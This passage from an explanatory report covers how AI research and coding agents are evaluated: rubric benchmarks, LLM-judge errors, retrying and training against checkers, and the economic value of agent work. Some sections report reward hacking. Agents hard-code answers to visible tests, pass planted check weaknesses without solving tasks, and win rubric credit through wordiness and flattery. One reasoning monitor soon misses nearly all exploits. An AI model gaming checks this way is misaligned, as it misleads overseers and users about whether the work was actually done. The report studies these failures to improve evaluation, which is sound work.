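2. The same model picks ten branches from the tree that would suit a single research task.
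3. It writes a request about their broader themes without listing the subjects themselves.
4. It writes one criterion for each link, asking whether the report covers the relation between the two subjects.

This produced 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks, and the agent sees only the request.

| Benchmark | Source of the criteria | Criteria per task | High score in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | People writing from scratch | 26 | 79.83 (LongCat) |
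| DeepResearch Bench II | Articles by experts | 71 | 51.35 (LongCat) |
| DRBench Pro | Links between Wikipedia articles | 306 | 57.04 (Claude Opus 5) |

LongCat's agent scores 28 points lower on the second benchmark than on the first. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and in the length and detail of their criteria lists, and a percentage of criteria met means little without knowing the criteria. On ResearchRubrics, the best agents of 2025 scored below 68 percent, mostly because they missed implicit requirements and reasoned poorly about what they found.

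### Breadth and depth in DRBench Pro

DRBench Pro arranges its criteria in a tree, which lets Huang and colleagues measure breadth and depth separately. Breadth is how well a report covers the ten branches, which have equal weight. If a report misses the first point in a branch, detail further along can partly make up for it. Depth is how far a report follows chains of related facts. The chains it develops best get the most weight, and facts that come after a gap get less credit.

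Overall coverage is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, √(breadth × depth). A report with a breadth of 80 and a depth of 20 scores 40, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50, so breadth can't fully make up for a lack of depth. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall coverage of the 16 agents, at 57.04 percent, with a breadth of 53.09 and a depth of 61.91. (The overall figure is slightly below 57.33, the geometric mean of those two averages, because the benchmark combines breadth and depth for each task before averaging.) Grok 4.5 came second with 50.98 percent.

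The tree seems to capture qualities that readers notice. Three experts rated 72 reports for overall quality, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with overall coverage, compared with 0.60 for the plain share of criteria met.

Even so, 57 percent coverage doesn't mean the report left out 43 percent of what its reader needed. Nobody asked the agent about those 300 relations, and a good report might skip many of them on purpose. The choice of Wikipedia as the source of the criteria also affects the scores. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53 percent with its own web search and 47.94 percent in a setup where every model searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The second setup also imposes its own research workflow, but searching the source of the criteria probably helps.

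Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the requests and the criteria, and another Claude model, Opus 5, came first. To check whether the test favoured Claude models, Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten tasks with Kimi K2.6 and retested four of the models. Opus 5 still had the highest average, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to determine how much of the original lead came from having a Claude model write the test.

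### RACE and the reference report

RACE, the part of DeepResearch Bench that grades quality, compares each report with another report. Du and colleagues had first tried grading reports on their own, and the judge gave nearly all of them high marks. In RACE, the judge first decides how much four dimensions should count for the task: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It then writes detailed criteria for each dimension, reads the report alongside a reference report, and scores both on every criterion. Weighted sums give each report a total, and the final score is:

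score = 100 × target / (target + reference)

A score of 50 means parity with the reference, as when both reports get 8 points. Against a reference with 8 points, a report with 6 scores 42.9 and one with 10 scores 55.6, which is the highest possible score if the judge marks out of 10. The formula compresses large differences in points into a narrow range of scores.

Converting scores back into ratios makes them easier to read. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research led with 48.88, which corresponds to about 96 percent of the reference's points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search scored 40.67, or about 69 percent. LongCat's agent scored 55.25 in September 2026, or about 123 percent. (These are approximate, because RACE averages the scores over tasks and not the ratios.)

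All these figures are relative to reference reports that Gemini Deep Research wrote in April 2025. LongCat's score therefore shows only that the judge rated its reports above those of a product that is now well over a year old, not that they are good. The judge in the 2025 results was also a Gemini model, so when Gemini Deep Research came first, a Gemini model was comparing its reports with other Gemini reports. A score just below 50 is what one would expect when a product is compared with itself, and the rankings did agree fairly well with human experts. But a reference from another company might have changed the order of the top two agents, which were less than two points apart. The LongCat run used GPT-5.5 as the judge, which is another reason not to compare its score with those from 2025.

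The same agents can also rank very differently under different criteria. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), researchers at OPPO rewrote the 100 tasks with more detailed instructions and added 419 checklist items (about four per task) based on experts' drafts. They graded 13 agent setups with both RACE and the checklists. Tongyi DeepResearch came last on RACE with a score of 30.06 but second on the checklists, where it passed 67.54 percent of the items. Gemini's agent came first on RACE and fourth on the checklists. A short checklist mainly tests whether a report did what the instructions required, while RACE also credits depth and readability.

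### Comparing two reports directly

Suppose a client asks for an assessment of Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. One report estimates the market's size and shows how the estimate changes with income and spending. Another describes what different groups of older people are likely to buy. Both could meet every requirement on a checklist, and the checklist wouldn't show which one is more useful.

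In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue for combining a list of criteria with direct comparison. Their benchmark has 40 tasks and reports from nine systems. An LLM judge first scores each report separately on 776 criteria, most of which concern what the task asked for. It then compares reports in pairs using 323 guidelines, mainly about reasoning, synthesis and readability. For each guideline, it finds the relevant passages in both reports and decides which report is better and by how much. It does this twice, swapping the order of the reports the second time, and can look up claims that might affect the verdict.

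People compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them, and the evaluator matched their judgment in 69 cases, or 86.25 percent. It identified none of the seven ties, so it agreed with people on 69 of the 73 pairs where they had a preference. That is impressive, but much of it may not be due to the method. The same model matched 67 of the 80 judgments when it was simply given both reports and asked which was better, and with so few pairs, the difference of two could easily be chance. Looking up claims did not change the number of matches. The full procedure used at least 688 million tokens for 360 reports.

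A second test was harder. Wu and colleagues took one report for each task and had a model produce an improved version, a worse version and an equivalent one, and people confirmed the changes. The evaluator had to classify each revision correctly:

| Method | Improvements recognised | Worse versions recognised | Equivalents recognised | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompareDR | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 | 64.2 |
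| Scoring each report separately | 6 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 29 of 39 | 37.8 |
| RACE | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 | 40.8 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. The method in the second row uses the same judge and covers the same points, but turns the comparison guidelines into scores from 1 to 5. It missed 34 of the 40 improvements, so comparison clearly helps here. CompareDR still performed much worse than its agreement with human preferences would suggest, and it missed or misjudged more than half of the changes that made reports worse. A company that used it to test an update to its agent might well ship a version that writes worse reports. The figures also somewhat overstate every method's performance, because Wu and colleagues used the same revisions to tune the threshold for calling two reports equivalent.

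CompareDR ranks ChatGPT Deep Research first with 83.08 and LongCat's agent second with 82.62. Meituan, which makes LongCat, employs several of the paper's authors, and four of them are also listed as authors on the LongCat report. Although the paper ranks a competitor first overall, LongCat leads by nearly eight points on reasoning, where scoring leaves more room for opinion than on coverage, so an independent repeat of that comparison would be useful.

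Direct comparison also shows only which report is better, not whether either is good enough to use, and better judges won't change that. CompareDR keeps the separate criteria for this reason.

### How judges go wrong

All these methods use LLM judges, and changing the judge can change the result. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three deep research systems on ResearcherBench, a benchmark of 65 questions about AI research with 931 weighted criteria:

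| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge (%) | Gemini 3 Flash as judge (%) | Original published score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.2 | 81.0 | 69.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 62.0 | 77.1 | 70.3 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9 | 61.8 | 44.1 |

Both newer judges scored Gemini's system above OpenAI's, while the original results had OpenAI's a point ahead. The size of Gemini's lead differs between the newer judges, and it is statistically significant with Claude as the judge but not with Gemini. OpenAI's score varies by 15 points depending on the judge, about twice the largest gap between the top two systems. The two newer judges gave the same verdict on individual criteria 78.5 percent of the time, and their agreement after correcting for chance was moderate (Cohen's κ = 0.53).

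CompareDR's rankings also depend on which model is the judge. On half of its tasks, DeepSeek ranked the systems exactly as GPT-5.5 did, but the rank correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 was only 0.4.

To see why judges fail, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, asked models to choose the better of two to four reports on the same question and then studied 52 wrong choices by hand:

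- In 33 cases, the judge used the wrong criteria, for instance by looking at features that the benchmark's rubric didn't consider important.
- In four, the judge lacked knowledge and treated a true statement as an invention.
- In four, it overlooked missing or made-up references, often in reports with precise figures.
- In four, it mistook length, headings and formatting for depth.

The other seven had different causes. Bias towards length and structure looks rare here, but Liu and colleagues had only kept reports whose lengths were within 10 percent of each other, to remove most of the opportunities for that error. It will probably be more common with real reports. The electric-field report from the start of this section is one example. An agent could exploit this bias by writing content that looks professional but has no evidence behind it. Over 39 percent of the failures that the OPPO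 researchers found were in writing the report, and this was a common one.

The largest category also needs some caution. In DeepResearch RewardBench, another model chooses the "correct" report by applying RACE or a benchmark's rubric, and people removed only the cases where they completely disagreed. One question concerned two ways of training small models, distillation and reinforcement learning. One report concentrated on why distillation works better, and the other on evidence for reinforcement learning. Explaining why distillation works better had the highest weight in the rubric, but all three judges, who had not seen the rubric, preferred the second report. It is hard to call that preference an error when both reports missed much of what the rubric listed.

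Liu and colleagues also found that judges do far better when they compare reports than when they score them one at a time. One Qwen3 model picked the better of two reports 81 percent of the time when it compared them, but only 52.5 percent of the time when it scored them separately, because its scores clustered around 80 and 85 and often tied. However, changing the order of the reports in a comparison moved accuracy by up to seven points. Chen and colleagues found much larger order effects in some models. Swapping two pieces of creative writing made GPT-4o-mini contradict itself in 78.7 percent of comparisons, while the rate for Kimi K2.6 was 10.6 percent.

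More guidance helps judges only on some tasks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rubrics raised judges' average accuracy on DeepResearch Bench reports from 55 to 71 percent but lowered it on systematic reviews in medicine. The best combination of model and guidance agreed with human experts 67 percent of the time across a range of long texts.

### When experts disagree

Automatic judges rarely match experts perfectly, partly because experts disagree with each other. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts read three reports on the same question and ranked them, with ties allowed. Two experts agreed on which of two reports was better 55.0 percent of the time, and the automatic score agreed with the experts 51.6 percent of the time. For DeepResearch Bench, Hwang and colleagues list 68.4 percent agreement between people and 71.3 percent between people and RACE. A judge can agree with an expert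 more often than a second expert does if its verdicts are close to the average opinion, but this doesn't make it right when opinions differ for good reasons.

As with nuggets, averages are more reliable than individual verdicts. Hwang and colleagues recommend preference rankings for comparing whole systems. On individual reports, the correlation between automatic scores and experts' rankings was 0.25, and it rose only to 0.36 when they left out cases where experts disagreed. To check a single measure such as relevance, they advise asking experts about that measure, because an overall preference doesn't show what caused it. Experts' verdicts also depended on how well they knew the particular subject, so an evaluator who hires computer scientists in general may get different results from one who hires people working on the exact problem.

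### What the grades leave out

These scores largely don't measure originality. A criterion taken from a published article or Wikipedia can only reward what someone has already written. If an agent notices that two studies contradict each other and works out why, it earns nothing unless the list's author noticed too, and it may even lose points on relevance.

Reasoning can be only partly graded. Graders can use a rubric to check that a forecast states its assumptions, and a judge can compare two arguments. CompareDR's verdicts on reasoning matched people's in 78.75 percent of pairs, but those people were judging which argument seemed better. A well-presented conclusion may not follow from the evidence, and a rubric written in advance won't include a criterion for a mistake that nobody expected. To find such a mistake, a reader has to work through the argument, and for a long report that is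 much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

A report also has to suit the reader's decision. An investor choosing between countries may need the report that estimates Japan's total market, while a company planning a home-delivery service needs the one that describes older people who live alone. Either might prefer two pages to forty. The request to assess the market doesn't identify the reader, so neither an expert nor a model can tell from the two reports which should score higher.

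## What happens when a check is used to select or train agents

Developers also use checks to select outputs and train models. In selection, an agent attempts a task several times and returns an attempt that passes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods raise the pass rate, but that doesn't make an accepted output more trustworthy.

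### The chance that an accepted output is right

Let p again be the share of outputs that are right, a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. A share p(1 − b) of all outputs is right and passes, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and passes. So:

chance that an accepted output is right = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Suppose a checker accepts every right output and 10 percent of wrong ones (a = 0.1, b = 0). If an agent gets 20 percent of its attempts right, 20 right and 8 wrong outputs pass in every 100 attempts, so 71 percent of accepted outputs are right. On a harder task where the agent gets only 1 percent right, 1 right output and about 10 wrong ones pass, so 9 percent of accepted outputs are right.

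The two error rates matter only through the ratio a / (1 − b), as dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 1 − b shows. A checker can therefore reject many right outputs and still be good for selection, provided it rejects wrong ones even more reliably. In SWEPATCHTEST, Lu and colleagues' benchmark of agent-written tests, Claude Opus 5's tests accepted 66.8 percent of right patches and 14.1 percent of wrong ones. GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted far fewer right patches and slightly fewer wrong ones. If a fifth of all patches are right, a patch that passes has a 54 percent chance of being right with Claude Opus 5's tests and 52 percent with GPT-5.6-sol's.

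### Retrying until something passes

If s is the chance that one attempt passes, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N. This approaches 100 percent as N grows, even if nearly all the passing outputs are wrong. With the same checker as before:

| Attempts right | Number of attempts | Something passes (%) | Accepted output is right (%) | User gets a right output (%) | User gets a wrong output (%) |
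|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 percent** | 1 | 28 | 71 | 20 | 8 |
| | 10 | 96 | 71 | 69 | 28 |
| | 50 | 100 | 71 | 71 | 29 |
| **1 percent** | 1 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| | 10 | 68 | 9 | 6 | 62 |
| | 50 | 100 | 9 | 9 | 91 |

Retrying helps a little on the hard task, raising the chance of a correct output from 1 to 9 percent. The chance can't rise any further, because the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be correct than the first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this limit and extends the formula to attempts from several models.

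So the number of attempts helps predict whether an accepted output is right only when there is a mixture of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are like the easier one in the table and half like the harder one. An output that passes on the first attempt is right 54 percent of the time, but when a task's first pass comes on the tenth attempt, the output is right only 26 percent of the time. Most of the easier tasks have already passed by then, so the late passes come mainly from the harder ones.

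In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval's original tests to choose programs and a much larger set of tests to see which programs were right. The share of wrong programs among those accepted grew with the number of attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. If a wrong output does c times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting an output is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). The same threshold applies to answering a question when wrong answers are penalized. At c = 4 the threshold is 80 percent, so even the 71 percent chance on the easier task is too low. At that value of c, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. At higher values it could be zero.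 The models are old, but the reasoning applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong outputs.

A check's false-positive rate changes as models get better. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's wrong programs are closer to being right. GPT-4o's accepted programs were still right more often than Vicuna-7B's, because it wrote far fewer wrong ones. But a false-positive rate measured on one model could be badly wrong for a better one.

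### Why training is different from retrying

Retrying doesn't change the agent, so the value of a stays the same for a given task. Training does change the agent, and it rewards a wrong output that passes the check as much as a right one. With the date parser's weak test suite, for example, the patch that still misreads 03/04/2026 gets the same reward as a real fix, and training makes both more likely.

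Training an agent against a checker can raise a, the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, even if the tests stay the same. In 100 attempts at the easier task, 20 outputs are right, 8 are wrong but pass, and 72 are wrong and fail. Suppose training makes all passing outputs more likely in the same proportion until none fail. The agent then produces 71 right outputs and 29 wrong ones. This is a large improvement, but the checker accepts all 29 wrong outputs, so a has risen from 10 to 100 percent. On the harder task, the same process gives 9 right outputs and 91 wrong ones.

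The real proportions may be even worse, because a single way of passing without doing the work may succeed on thousands of tasks, while each task needs its own correct solution.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model passed checks without doing the task, in an experiment designed to provoke this behavior. They planted weaknesses in the checks of 256 software projects and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pass those checks. The model had first learned from 11,000 worked examples, 3,000 of which passed without doing the task. It rarely did this during the first 50 training steps, but in the last 10 of the 160 steps, 66 percent of its attempts passed without solving the task.

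On 120 other tasks with similar weaknesses, the figure was 83 percent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts really solved the task was 21.7 percent, no better than the 24.2 percent before training. Ordinary training has no planted weaknesses and usually doesn't teach models to exploit them, so these rates are weak evidence about commercial models. But the experiment shows that a pass rate can rise steeply without the model getting better at solving the tasks.

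Agents can also fit their work to tests without training, if they can see the tests and revise their code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the features as a user would. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test required both in one query.

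The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on which of three methods it used to organise its revisions. The largest gap in any run was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose reference solution had more than 25,000. Some programs therefore passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap.

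Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as exploitation of the tests, which goes too far. Combining features is harder than building them separately, so an agent that made honest mistakes would also have a gap, and its program would still be broken for the user. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill were a large part of the cause. Still, some cases were plainly deliberate, such as a 2,900-line program that hard-coded answers to the visible tests and did none of the work.

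### Rubric rewards for research answers

A research agent can raise its reward by citing more pages, writing longer reports or echoing the wording of likely rubric criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the ways models win credit from rubric judges.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions and rewarded it for meeting rubric criteria. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers but did not affect the reward. When GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, provided the reward, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65 percent at the end. The judge's most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion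 when the answer met only one part.

With the stronger judge GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected only 15 to 21 percent of the new medical credits, and the share didn't rise. But the rubric was incomplete. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so adding material usually raised the score.

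The judges without a rubric were also language models and could be wrong. But LLM judges tend to rate longer answers as deeper, and the trained model's answers were longer, so the judges' preference for the original is fairly convincing.

Rubric rewards can also produce real gains. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model research each question before writing a rubric for it, then trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on 1,000 such tasks. With rubrics from GPT-5, the agent's score rose from 69.9 to 73.7 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, and from 39.4 to 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench. Both benchmarks use LLM judges, so the agent could have learned to produce answers that LLM judges in general score highly.

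GPQA is a better test of that possibility, because it consists of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key and played no part in the reward. The score rose from 50.8 to 54.0 with GPT-5's rubrics and to 57.3 with Gemini's. On MMLU, a broader multiple-choice test, the score fell by 1.5 points with GPT-5's rubrics and rose by 2 with Gemini's. Some of the improvement therefore extends beyond scoring well with a judge, although a multiple-choice score can't show that the agent writes better reports.

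In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts compare 5,651 pairs of reports, with at least three experts per pair. They then trained a model to write rubrics that gave the preferred report the higher score. On pairs not used in training, these rubrics agreed with the experts 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.8 percent for rubrics from GPT-5 and 48.8 percent for a fixed general rubric, which is no better than chance. Individual experts agreed with each other 71.4 percent of the time, so the learned rubrics came fairly close to the most agreement that could be expected.

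Training an agent with these rubrics as the reward raised its DeepResearch Bench score from 41.8 to 49.3, or from about 72 to 97 percent of the reference reports' points. Training with GPT-5's rubrics raised it only to 43.4. The difference is large, but an LLM judge assigned the scores, so there is less evidence from people for the quality of the trained agent's reports than for the quality of the rubrics.

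Letting an agent write its own rubrics is riskier. Mei and colleagues also had models write the rubrics for their own next round of training. This worked for up to three rounds with the small model. When they deliberately trained a larger model past the third round, its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. In the third round, the share of rewards at or near the top or bottom of the scale had jumped from 5.4 to 19.5 percent, which was a warning sign.

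### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Hidden tests expose the problem well, as SpecBench's gaps show, but they are less effective at fixing it. If hidden tests determine the reward, the model can learn from the rewards what the tests miss, even if it never sees them. Developers therefore need another set of tests that affects neither the reward nor the choice of which version to keep.

The evidence for stronger checkers is better, especially if someone keeps improving them during training. Lu, Mao and colleagues had a model repair the tests whenever an attempt appeared to exploit them. A repair took effect only if the exploit then failed and known good solutions still passed. Over the run, the share of attempts that passed without solving the task fell from 36.9 to 0.06 percent, and the chance of a real solution in eight attempts on other tasks rose to 46.7 percent.

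Withholding the reward from attempts flagged by the same detector, which examined how the code ran, also nearly eliminated exploitation, but the chance of a real solution reached only 38.3 percent. Using the model's written reasoning as well as its code to decide when to penalise it failed, because the monitor soon caught fewer than 1 percent of the exploits. The repair method has so far been shown to work mainly on planted weaknesses, and it can fix only what the detector flags.

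Adding more judges is a weaker way to improve a check, because judges often make the same mistakes. When Iyengar examined eight LLM judges on mathematics answers, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict made almost no difference in mathematics. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, it raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

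Varying the criteria during training slows the decline in answer quality. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on science rubrics and scored its ResearchQA answers with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5 percent around step 200 and fell to about 46 percent by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. Late in training, every answer ran up to the length limit. When the researchers left out a random half of the criteria at each step, the stronger judge's score peaked at 69.8 percent and fell to about 53 percent by step 600.

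Rotation helped, but stopping at the peak would have helped far more. Stopping in time requires an independent judge, since the training judge gave no sign that anything was wrong. Yang and colleagues note that their stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training step.

Human review of a sample has the least experimental evidence here, but it directly estimates the most important quantity, the chance that an accepted output is right. A reviewer needs only a random sample of accepted outputs, and doesn't need to know p, a or b. If 71 of 100 are right, the true share is probably between 61 and 79 percent.

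Iyengar's results suggest that even a modest sample with known answers is worth having. He used such samples to choose how many attempts to make, which models to use and how strictly to check. The best version of his method came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting, while each fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. One fixed rule used an LLM judge to filter patches when the agent had only one attempt, which cut the share of issues it resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent because the judge threw away good patches. (The known answers came from keys and fuller tests, so the experiments show the value of measuring a checker's errors, not how reliably people find them.)

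Each version of the agent needs a new sample, because training may have changed which mistakes get through the check. The sample should also include extra outputs from hard tasks and late attempts, as long as the reviewer corrects for this when estimating the overall share.

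## From a passed check to economic value

The value of an agent's output is the gain over what would have happened without the agent, minus the full cost of getting the output. If the company with the faulty date parser would otherwise have paid a developer $200 to fix it, an accepted patch from an agent saves $200 before costs. The patch would still pass its tests but save nothing if the company no longer needed the parser for European invoices.

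### A formula for net value

For a single task, the average net value is:

net value = qv − c − h − eL

- q is the chance that someone accepts the output and uses it.
- v is what a used output is worth, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- c is the cost of running the agent.
- h is the cost of checking the output.
- e is the chance that a harmful error gets through the check.
- L is the cost of such an error.

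The company pays c and h for every attempt, including the ones it rejects, so neither is multiplied by q.

Suppose v is $200, q is 0.5, c is $5, h is $40, e is 0.05 and L is $500. On average, used outputs bring in $100, running the agent and checking its output cost $45, and errors cost $25, so the net value is $30. If checking costs $70 instead of $40, the net value is zero.

Using only the 62 percent test pass rate overstates the value about fourfold, because $200 times 0.62, minus the $5 running cost, is $119 rather than $30. Of the $89 difference, $24 comes from assuming that every passing patch gets used, $40 from leaving out the cost of checking and $25 from leaving out the cost of errors. The $24 portion can be much larger in practice, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted only about 39 percent of the AI patches that had passed.

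The quantities also depend on each other. A more careful check raises h and lowers e, so spending another $20 on checking is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a harmful error by more than 4 percentage points.

### Scoring by price

The worth of an output, v, is hard to observe, so some benchmarks use the task's price instead and add up the prices of the tasks an agent solved. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks priced at $50 each and one priced at $900. An agent that solves only the two $50 tasks has a success rate of 67 percent and earns $100, while one that solves only the $900 task has a success rate of 33 percent and earns $900.

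SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, did this with more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. Prices ranged from $50 for a simple bug fix to $32,000 for a complex feature. According to Noever and McKee, the best model in the original study earned roughly $400,000 by solving about 26 percent of the coding tasks and 45 percent of the management tasks, which required it to choose between proposals.

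Noever and McKee's own benchmark is a weaker guide to value. They predicted each task's price from the job's skill tags, such as "machine learning", so the price reflects pay for similar jobs rather than an amount anyone paid for that task. Their totals are also inconsistent. They give an average price of $306 for 1,115 tasks, which implies a total of about $341,000, but they put the total at $1.6 million and report that Claude 3.5 Haiku earned $1.52 million.

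Weighting tasks by price can change which model ranks first. In the office benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, GLM-5.2 has the highest unweighted score among the models, at 17.91 against 17.51 for Qwen3.7-Plus. When each task counts in proportion to its price, Qwen3.7-Plus leads by 106.50 to 93.51. A few expensive tasks can decide the weighted ranking, so it is less stable than a ranking by plain success rate.

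Benchmarks also leave out much of what a client pays for. A freelancer may spend an hour finding out what the client wants and another on changes after the first draft, and may have to put things right if the work later causes damage. Benchmarks usually supply complete instructions, allow one submission and end there. Xu and colleagues point out that work often isn't finished when it's delivered, because other people still have to assess it, approve it or add to it. An agent that "earns" $900 on a benchmark has done the part of the job described in the instructions, and the client, or someone the client pays, still has to do the rest.

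### GDPval and the cost of a second look

Professionals can also judge finished work directly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built a benchmark for OpenAI with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, finance and engineering. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task comes with the deliverable that a professional produced. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation compared unlabelled deliverables from people and models, which took over an hour per comparison. (The blinding was imperfect. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.)

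The best of the seven models in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's deliverable in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI has since reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4. The measure is somewhat imprecise, since two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71 percent of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much money the models would save. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, at a cost of $361, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, at a cost of $86. In the simplest scenario that includes review, the professional runs the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Writing H for the cost of doing the task by hand, the expected cost is c + h + (1 − q)H. Subtracting this from H gives the saving:

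saving = qH − c − h

This is the net-value formula with v equal to H and no term for harmful errors. For q, the paper uses how often experts preferred the model's work:

| Model | Win rate (%) | Times cheaper, without review | Times cheaper, with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2 | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | 474 | 1.18 |

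GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, which makes it look 474 times cheaper than a person if only production costs are compared. After adding the cost of reviewing its work and redoing what fails, it saves about $54 on a $361 task. GPT-4o loses about $41 per task, because each review costs $86 and people usually discard the work. A model has to win about 24 percent of the time to cover the cost of reviewing its work.

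The saving depends heavily on what counts as good enough. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they rated about 29 percent as bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the human version, and in 23 percent of the ratings the second expert preferred the model's work. If the professional redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, q would be about 0.82 and the saving about $210 per task. That figure overstates the value because it treats an acceptable deliverable as worth as much as a better one. But $54 is probably too low, since few people would redo seven hours of work for a version that might be slightly better.

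The paper acknowledges that its analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which could matter more. About 3 percent of GPT-5's losing deliverables were catastrophic, for instance because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. That is nearly 2 percent of all tasks. If reviewers missed every one of these, an average loss of about $3,000 each would cancel the $54 saving per task, though reviewers would presumably catch most of them.

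In the paper's main scenario, the professional can run the model several times before doing the task by hand. With no limit on attempts, GPT-5's figure rises from 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper. However, the calculation applies the average win rate to every task and attempt. Failures tend to fall on the same tasks, as with the retries in the previous section, so the professional would have to review many more attempts on the hard ones. The paper also notes an error in the other direction, because people get faster at reviewing and improve their instructions after a failed attempt.

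All of these figures are for tasks that someone had already worked out and described in detail, which takes time at work. To test how much the detail matters, the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### The Remote Labor Index

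*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work as the commissioned project. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who sold them samples of past work. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the median cost was $200.

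The agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether to accept it. The researchers had tried a list of criteria for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each rejected 97 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time.

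In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, so the projects it completed paid less than average. Many deliverables had corrupted files or were incomplete, such as an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes.

The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1 percent for Fable 5. That figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 percent. The newer agents also had better tools, including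 a second agent that criticised each draft, so the improvement isn't entirely due to better models.

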